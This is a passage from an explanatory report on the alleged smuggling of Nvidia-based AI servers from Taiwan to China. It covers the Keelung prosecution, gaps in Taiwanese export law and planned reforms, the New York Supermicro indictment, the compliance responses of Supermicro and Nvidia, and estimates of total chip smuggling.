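| Ordinary company in mainland China | No, unless the server is listed or there are signs of a weapons-related use | Fine of NT$60,000 to NT$3 million, suspension from trading, or loss of registration | Permit needed; up to five years in prison for exporting without one |
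| Huawei | Yes, because Huawei is on the entity list | The same fine, suspension or loss of registration | Permit needed; up to five years in prison for exporting without one |
| Indonesian reseller | No, unless the server is listed or the exporter has reason to suspect a controlled use or user further on | The same fine, suspension or loss of registration | Permit needed; a fine or trading ban, with prison possible if the exporter was really sending the server to China |

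The entity list makes a permit compulsory for a sale to Huawei, but it does not make China a restricted area for servers. As the notice is worded, even a company that sent Huawei a server without a permit would face the same administrative penalties as one that sent a listed good to Indonesia without a permit.

The Indonesian sale is closest to what prosecutors describe, since most of the servers took that route. An exporter who honestly sells an unlisted server to a reseller in Jakarta may have no further duty under Taiwanese export law if nothing about the deal looks suspicious. If the exporter already has a buyer in China and names the Indonesian firm as the final user, the false declaration can be an offence, as in the Keelung case, but the server's journey to China is still not an offence.

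The trade administration may have another way to penalise such an exporter. Article 17 of the Act forbids exporters to damage the country's reputation or disturb trade by improper means, and Article 28 allows fines of up to NT$3 million. A fine would not depend on whether the server was listed. The prosecutors have said that the defendants damaged Taiwan's international image, but reports of the case mention no such fine.

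### The plan to make it a crime

After the May arrests, the trade administration told exporters to obey both Taiwan's export controls and those of other major countries, and not to swap or relabel goods, according to the Central News Agency. The administration mentioned the US restrictions on AI servers, but Taiwan could not prosecute a company just for ignoring them.

In June, Bloomberg reported that officials were considering stricter rules that would cover sales to every customer in China, instead of only to companies on the entity list (published in the Taipei Times as *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China*, 2026). One of Bloomberg's sources expected Taiwan to set a threshold for processing power, much as Washington does. TechNews reported that the ministry responded on the evening of 9 June and published an updated entity list at the same time.

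Legislators also pressed for tighter controls. On 17 June Kung told the Legislative Yuan's economics committee that his ministry had started work on amendments, according to TechNews. He said other departments, including those for national security and finance, had to agree on them first.

In July, the Legislative Yuan's Legal Bureau, which advises legislators, recommended applying the controls earlier, as the Epoch Times reported in *防戰略性高科技貨品繞道出口 立院法制局：管制時點應提前* (2026). The bureau wanted checks before a transaction to prevent companies from sending goods through third countries. This would address a weakness, because an export permit matters only when goods are about to leave Taiwan. By then, a reseller may already have the servers and a customer for them.

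Taiwan also made commitments to the United States in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, signed in February 2026, under which Washington cut tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15 per cent in exchange for investment and other concessions. Kung said in October that some of Taiwan's controls would "correspond to American ones" because of these commitments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. The planned penalty is the one already in Article 27.

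*Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reported in November that the ministry planned to align its rules with the US Foreign Direct Product Rule, but it is unclear how closely. Taiwan could simply require permits for the same goods, or it could go much further and try to control servers built abroad with Taiwanese technology.

The Legislative Yuan held a public hearing on amending the Foreign Trade Act on 2 November. The broadcaster PTS reported in *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國* (2026) that the restrictions on China leave out integrated circuits and carry no criminal penalty for exporting them, much the same problem the prosecutors had encountered. The ministry was working on a wider package of measures.

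Kung gave no starting date when he confirmed the reform in October, and it had not taken effect by early December. On 6 December the ministry said it was still studying wider controls and discussing them with companies, according to *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers* (Stan, 2026). It had also held 18 sessions that year to remind businesses to follow Taiwanese and foreign rules and check their customers.

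The ministry may be able to make the central change without the legislature. Article 13 lets it announce which goods it controls and which areas are restricted for them, so it could add AI servers to the dual-use list and extend the restriction on China beyond the 12 kinds of equipment. It would have to do both, because if it only added the servers to the list, unlicensed exports to China would still be punishable only by a fine or trading ban.

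The last revision of the control list took effect 86 days after its announcement, and 60 of those days were for comments. Other changes, such as a prison term longer than five years, would require amending the Act.

No change in the law will affect the charges in Keelung, because under Article 1 of Taiwan's Criminal Code, a court can convict people only of something that was a crime when they did it.

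### What a specific offence would add

Supporters of the reform can point out that the maximum administrative fine, NT$3 million, is less than 0.5 per cent of the alleged gain of NT$675 million and about a third of the gain on a single server. Losing the right to trade would hurt an established exporter but might have little effect on a firm whose owners can register another company.

Taiwan's Administrative Penalty Act makes the contrast less extreme, because it lets authorities exceed a maximum fine if the offender gained more than that amount. They would still have to calculate the gain and collect the fine, and the person who received most of the gain might be abroad. A prison sentence also deters employees who would not have to pay their company's fine.

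However, prison is already possible in this case because breach of trust carries the same five-year maximum sentence as Article 27. The planned offence would therefore deter people mainly by making conviction more likely.

An export charge would be easier to prove against the exporters. Prosecutors would have to show that the goods were controlled, that they went to China without a permit and that the defendant knew what he was doing, but not that Nvidia or Supermicro lost anything. That would help when a vendor does not consider itself a victim, or when its own managers approved the diversion and so did not betray the company.

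A careful exporter could currently avoid criminal charges in Taiwan. For example, a company might honestly buy 64 servers for a Taiwanese data centre, change its plans six months later and sell them to an ordinary customer in China, declaring the goods and destination correctly. Washington might pursue the company for breaking US law, but a Taiwanese prosecutor would have no false document and no obvious breach of trust to charge. Bloomberg also reported that existing laws can be harder to apply and limit the cases Taiwan can bring.

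The new offence would do less to simplify a case against someone like Chang, who allegedly helped get the order approved but did not ship anything. To convict him as an accomplice, prosecutors would have to prove that he knew the servers were going to China without a permit, so they might still rely on breach of trust.

It would be easier to hold companies responsible than it is in the Keelung case, where only individuals face charges. Article 27 requires a fine for the company as well, and the resulting suspension from trading could cost a large distributor far more than NT$3 million.

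### Reasons for caution

Taiwan would be imprisoning people to support a policy that another government sets and often changes. Washington changed its rules for Nvidia's H20 chip twice in 2025, for example. If Taiwan copied a US threshold and was slow to update it, an exporter could hold a US licence and still commit a crime in Taiwan. The ministry could reduce this risk by granting a permit to anyone with the corresponding US licence, but that would leave the decision largely to Washington.

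For the entity list, a researcher quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) recommended that Taiwan review the companies the United States listed before 2022 and fill gaps in its own controls, without automatically adopting every US decision. The same approach could work for goods. Taiwan has its own reasons to keep powerful computing hardware from the Chinese military, and a control based on those reasons would be easier to defend when US policy changes.

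China is likely to object in any case. When Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its entity list, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused Taiwan's ruling party of trying to win favor with the United States. China also introduced rules against foreign sanctions in April 2026. Researchers at the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, a Taiwanese think tank, warn that companies face two conflicting sets of security rules, according to Sun Media's *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制 伺服器供應鏈啟動合規評估* (2026). Taiwanese engineers working in Shanghai and other Chinese cities could face enforcement action or limits on leaving the country.

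Taiwan's leaders have been uneasy about restricting chip exports before. In 2025 the government limited exports to South Africa during a dispute over the location of Taiwan's representative office there, but reversed the decision two days later. The foreign minister said afterwards that Taiwan did not want to use semiconductors as a weapon. Controls against smuggling have a different purpose, but they would affect a much larger part of the industry.

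The burden on honest exporters would also be substantial. Ernst & Young finds that many companies still check products by hand and struggle to identify the final user when goods pass through several distributors. Since 19 November, the United States has required licences for certain advanced chips going to countries including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The server maker Gigabyte has already paused some orders for Southeast Asia, which accounts for 20 to 25 per cent of its server business, while it waits for licences. Requiring a Taiwanese permit as well could add a second delay to the same shipments.

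This burden depends heavily on how the ministry writes the rule. Requiring permits for powerful servers going to China would affect few lawful sales, because exporters already need US permission for most of them, but requiring permits for every AI server leaving Taiwan would affect a large share of the world's supply. The ministry could reduce the burden by issuing permits that cover several shipments to a trusted buyer, which its regulations already allow for exporters with approved internal controls.

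The existing offences of breach of trust and forgery also cover most of what prosecutors allege in Keelung, and the ministry could add the suspected Chinese buyers to its entity list without creating a new crime. But the people behind a front company can replace it within weeks, and an unlicensed sale to a listed company in China would currently bring only administrative penalties, so a longer entity list would not close the gap.

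Transshipment is the harder drafting problem. Only 16 of the 74 servers allegedly went straight from Taiwan to China. For the 50 that passed through Indonesia, a court would have to decide whether the exporter had sent them to Indonesia or to China, and prosecutors would need evidence that the onward journey was planned from the start. The eight that went through Japan and Hong Kong pose another problem, because Taiwanese law generally treats Hong Kong separately from the mainland. A rule that restricted only exports to "mainland China" could let smugglers argue that they had exported to somewhere else.

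## Other prosecutions in Taiwan and the United States

The claim that the Keelung case is Taiwan's first of its kind comes from journalists. In May, Bloomberg wrote of a first crackdown on semiconductor smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *After $2.5 billion Supermicro smuggling bust, Nvidia CEO urges company to fix* refers to the first formal crackdown on illicit exports of AI hardware. Stanciuc (2026) refers to the island's first criminal probe of this type in *Taiwan detains an Nvidia employee as its chip-smuggling probe reaches the chipmaker*.

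The claim is plausible if it covers only hardware, since Taiwan had already prosecuted people for taking chip secrets. In August 2025, for example, prosecutors charged three people with stealing details of TSMC's two-nanometre manufacturing process. Earlier cases over shipments of AI servers are harder to rule out. Sending a server to China was not itself a crime, so the courts could have handled such a case as ordinary forgery or a customs offence without anyone calling it chip smuggling.

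The United States had already charged people over servers that passed through Taiwan. That case also involves Supermicro, and the sums are much larger.

### The New York indictment

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three people who worked for or with Supermicro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a 71-year-old US citizen, co-founded the company and was a senior vice president and board member. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, 53, worked in its Taiwan office. The US Department of Justice calls him a general manager, while Supermicro calls him a sales manager in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, 44, was a contractor whom prosecutors describe as a "fixer".

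Steven Chang is not Nvidia's Chang, and 何 describes the Keelung investigation as independent of the American one.

According to the US Department of Justice, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers from Supermicro as if for the company's own use. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 from there. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes to be sent to China. The group allegedly prepared false records naming Company-1 as the end user so that Supermicro would approve the orders.

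Company-1 spent US$2.5 billion on Supermicro servers in 2024 and 2025, and news reports often give that figure as the value of the smuggled servers. The Justice Department says servers worth at least US$510 million went to China, but that figure covers only late April to mid-May 2025. Much of the rest may have gone there as well, but the department has not published a total.

Liaw's messages may explain the rush in those weeks. Fortune (2026) quotes one in which he offered to ship 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips by February and added, "Let us run fast before May 13!" That date was 120 days after the Biden administration announced, with 120 days' notice, limits on AI chip sales to most of the world, including Southeast Asia. If Liaw had that deadline in mind, he expected Company-1 to lose easy access to the chips. The Trump administration dropped the rule just before companies had to comply.

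The executive who received this message later sent Liaw a news article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China and wrote that he was very concerned. Liaw reassured him and kept asking about orders. In August 2025 a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department press release about more arrests, and Liaw replied with a row of sobbing emojis.

Prosecutors can use such messages to argue that Liaw knew the trade was illegal. The Keelung prosecutors have to prove something similar about Nvidia's Chang, but no comparable messages from him are public.

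### The dummy servers

The inspection in the Keelung case took place before any servers had arrived, so Flying Tiger only had to show a room. Company-1 had to satisfy inspectors who came after delivery, when the servers were already in China. The defendants allegedly filled its warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas of Supermicro's machines.

Supermicro's own staff carried out one such audit in August 2025, and the US Department of Commerce later arranged an inspection. Before that inspection, Sun and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes, while surveillance cameras recorded them. Chen reports in *Supermicro co-founder charged in US$2.5 billion AI chip smuggling scheme to China* that one defendant allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

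A second visit to Chief Telecom might therefore not have exposed the Keelung scheme, because an inspector who only counts boxes and reads labels can miss a dummy server. Switching the servers on would reveal the dummies. The August audit took place only weeks before the Chief Telecom inspection of 10 September 2025. If both sets of allegations are true, Supermicro employees helped people in two countries deceive the company's inspectors at almost the same time.

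### A guilty plea and a trial in March

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 under a deal with prosecutors, and the court will sentence him in September 2027, according to Constantin (2026) in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. He admitted four counts, which Patel (2026) lists in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* as the three conspiracies in the March indictment and obstruction of justice.

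Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial was due to start in November 2026, but in June his lawyer revealed that a federal grand jury had demanded documents from Supermicro, and argued that the documents could help the defence. Gerut (2026) reported in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* that the trial is now set for March 2027.

Patel suggests that Sun's plea could make him a witness against Liaw. A defendant who agrees to testify usually does so before sentencing, so that the judge can consider his help. The dates would allow this, since Sun's sentencing comes six months after the trial is due to begin. However, neither side has announced that Sun will cooperate.

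Steven Chang has not appeared in court. His whereabouts are not public, but he is a citizen of Taiwan, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. If he is in Taiwan, American prosecutors may have to wait until he leaves. Taiwan could try him itself, but without an export offence to charge, its prosecutors would face the same difficulties as in Keelung.

In early October, US prosecutors brought another case, charging a California man with sending AI servers worth US$300 million to China, Constantin reports.

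### The Keelung and New York cases compared

No official price for the Keelung servers has been published. In *AI Chip Smuggling Nets Nvidia Manager in Taiwan*, Mills (2026) estimates that the 56 servers customs stopped were worth more than US$15 million, or about US$270,000 each, but prosecutors have not confirmed this. Mirror Weekly's figure comes to about US$440,000 each. On these estimates, the full order of 130 was worth between US$35 million and US$57 million, and Company-1 allegedly bought at least 40 times as much.

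| | Keelung | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 130 bought, of which 74 reached China | No total published; an FBI official spoke of hundreds diverted |
| Value | About US$35 million to US$57 million for all 130 (unofficial) | About US$2.5 billion bought; at least US$510 million diverted in a few weeks |
| Route | From Taiwan to China directly, through Indonesia, or through Japan and Hong Kong | From the United States to Taiwan, then Southeast Asia, then China |
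| Role of insiders | An Nvidia manager and Supermicro sales managers allegedly helped an outside buyer | A Supermicro co-founder and a manager in Taiwan allegedly directed the buyer |
| Offences charged over the servers | Breach of trust and document forgery | Conspiracy to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States |
| Maximum prison sentence | 5 years | 20 years for the export count and 5 years for each of the others |
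| Status in early December 2026 | Before the Keelung District Court | One guilty plea, one trial due in March 2027, one fugitive |

The FBI official's "hundreds" looks low. At US$400,000 per server, US$510 million would buy about 1,275 servers.

### Why the maximum sentences differ

The New York prosecutors could charge the defendants with conspiring to export servers without a licence. They have to prove that the defendants knowingly planned to send controlled servers to China, whether or not Supermicro lost money. Congress treats this as a national security offence, so the maximum sentence is 20 years. The Keelung prosecutors had to use a law meant to protect employers and other principals from disloyal agents. Its maximum sentence is five years, which is more typical of a property crime.

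The difference also affects people outside the vendors. Sun, a contractor, faced the same 20-year count as the co-founder. In Keelung, the breach of trust charge against an outsider such as Flying Tiger's president depends on an insider's guilt.

The likely sentences in the two countries are closer together than the maximums. US judges consult advisory guidelines, which start at roughly five to six and a half years for a first offender who evaded national security export controls. The range rises if the defendant led the scheme, abused a position of trust or obstructed justice, and falls with a guilty plea. Someone with a minor role could therefore get a sentence close to the five years that prosecutors want for four of the Keelung defendants. Liaw, whom US prosecutors describe as a leader, risks a much longer sentence.

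Taiwan's planned export offence would not close this gap, because its maximum would also be five years.

### Supermicro's account of both cases

Supermicro is not a defendant in either case. On the day the New York indictment became public, Supermicro put Liaw and Steven Chang on leave and ended its contract with Sun. Five days later its chief executive and co-founder, Charles Liang, announced that all three had left and that Liaw had resigned from the board. In *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang*, Liang (2026) wrote that the company appeared to be "a victim of the elaborate schemes".

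That argument is harder to make about Liaw than about an ordinary employee, because he was on the board that oversaw the company. It fits the breach of trust charges in Keelung better, because the alleged Supermicro insiders in that case were sales managers.

In May, Supermicro took credit for the first three Keelung arrests. It said it had vetted its original sale to a reseller rigorously, beyond what governments require, and blamed the risks of resale through several parties. If the prosecutors are right, the deception began during the vetting, because Lin had told the buyer how to pass it.

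In July, Supermicro's *Taiwan Business Update* (2026), a letter to customers, stated that the company had been giving the Taiwanese authorities information for several months. That would mean it started before the first searches on 20 May. Supermicro does not specify what it provided or when, so it is hard to judge how much it contributed to the case, which reportedly began with a tip about drugs.

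The same letter helps explain the conflicting reports of a search at Supermicro's offices in June. The company denied a raid but confirmed that it had arranged access to four employees' desks and electronic devices. It put all four on leave, and by August Lin and Wang no longer worked there.

### The internal investigation

In April, two independent directors, Scott Angel and Tally Liu, began investigating the New York allegations. They hired the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson, which brought in the consultancy AlixPartners to examine the accounts. Supermicro also started a separate review of its trade compliance programme under its general counsel, Yitai Hu.

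On 20 August, four days before the Keelung indictment, Supermicro (2026) announced that the directors had found no evidence that any current senior manager knew of the alleged scheme or of any actual diversion. They also found no sign that the company sold controlled products directly to known restricted parties or locations, or that its financial statements were unreliable.

The first finding does not cover Liaw, because he was no longer a manager. The second would be true even if every allegation in both cases were correct, because Supermicro sold to intermediaries in both. The investigators examined the transactions in the US indictment and those of "a selection of other customers", but the company did not say whether Albatron or Flying Tiger was among them.

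Gerut notes that the announcement did not mention the Taiwanese investigation or the grand jury subpoena. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, had also demanded documents about customers, including the customer in the New York case. Mark Newman, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, saw the announcement as an attempt to move on.

In 2024, after Supermicro's auditor resigned, the board commissioned an investigation that included a review of 11 export transactions. The investigation found no evidence that anyone at the company had evaded export controls or knew of diverted products, but the later indictment alleges that Liaw's scheme was already under way.

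That 2024 investigation also recommended immediately replacing the chief financial officer, David Weigand. He was still in the post in August 2026. Mark Long had replaced him by mid-October, according to Gerut's *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024* (2026).

### Changes to Supermicro's checks

As a result of the 2026 investigation, Supermicro took action against employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policies or its code of conduct, and dismissed some of them. The company did not name them, say how many there were, or connect any of them to the Keelung case.

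Supermicro promoted DeAnna Luna to acting chief compliance officer in March and had her report to the general counsel. A compliance officer who answers to the legal department, rather than to the people responsible for sales, is better placed to stop an order. The board also adopted all the investigation's recommendations, and the company had carried out some by August.

It has not published the recommendations, so customers and regulators relying on its public statements cannot tell whether sales staff may still attend site inspections for their own orders, or whether someone now tests the servers after delivery.

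### Huang's criticism and Nvidia's own changes

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, criticised Supermicro three days after the first Keelung searches. He told reporters at a Taipei airport that Nvidia was rigorous in explaining the rules to its partners, but "ultimately Super Micro has to run their own company". He said he hoped the company would improve its compliance. Huang rarely comments on such matters at partner companies, according to a Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore. DIGITIMES put Supermicro's share of Nvidia's revenue at about 9 per cent.

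His remarks placed the responsibility with Supermicro, although Nvidia itself had released the Keelung order.

By the beginning of July, before investigators detained Chang, Nvidia was reportedly tightening its own checks on AI servers. *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026) linked the move to the Supermicro investigations. Nvidia has not publicly set out new rules for site inspections.

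The changes Nvidia has announced followed a different controversy, in which Huang resigned in November after reports of an affair with an executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore-based chip buyer. The board reinstated him on 23 November. Dotson (2026), in *Nvidia reverses course, reinstating Jensen Huang as CEO*, reports that the board also formed a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls and national security, and was looking for a chief compliance officer.

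In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told the US Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that Nvidia had also created the post of vice president of global intelligence. Nvidia's chief security officer will report directly to Huang. He testified that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China or would do so. He did not discuss the Keelung case.

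The measure most relevant to the Keelung case is Fleet Intelligence, a technology that Huang said Nvidia had deployed to help detect and prevent smuggling, though he did not explain how it works. A system that regularly identified running chips and estimated their location could expose both a dummy server and a real one that had left Taiwan. But the buyer's servers would have to stay in contact with Nvidia, and a smuggler would disconnect them, so the system would help only if Nvidia investigated servers that stopped responding.

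### How 74 servers compare with total smuggling

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the best recent estimate of the whole trade. The group estimates that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total computing power.

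Researchers use the H100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, as a common unit of computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they convert another chip by dividing its peak speed in low-precision calculations by the H100's. On Nvidia's specifications, a B300 is worth about 2.3 H100s by this measure, so the estimated 592 chips in the 74 servers would equal about 1,350 H100s.

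| Epoch AI's estimate through 2025 | H100-equivalents | Size of the 74 servers relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| Low end | 290,000 | About 0.5 per cent |
| Median | 660,000 | About 0.2 per cent |
| High end | 1.6 million | Less than 0.1 per cent |

These percentages only compare sizes, because the 74 servers are not strictly part of the total. Most of them probably left Taiwan in 2026, after the period the total covers.

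The New York shipments would be a larger share, at 1.5 to 3.5 per cent of the median estimate. If the servers in the US$510 million shipments cost US$400,000 each and held eight chips each, they contained about 10,200 chips. Patel names H200s, each equivalent to about one H100, and B200s, each equivalent to about 2.3. The shipments would then total 10,000 to 23,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI started from indictments and investigative reports, which point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. It then estimated a higher total because much smuggling goes undetected. The low end of its range is close to the documented figure, but the median depends heavily on assumptions about undetected cases. The documented cases also include allegations that courts have not tested.

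An earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS 2025) put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 alone at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. Like the later estimate, it extrapolated from known cases, but it counted chips of all kinds rather than H100-equivalents, so comparing the two medians does not show how fast smuggling grew.

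Converting everything to H100s also understates what a buyer gets from a B300, because the conversion leaves out memory. A B300 has more than three times as much memory as a standard H100, which makes it easier to run large models on a few chips.

Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without smuggling them, by renting computing time in foreign data centres. 何 reports that US legislators are considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to this kind of access.
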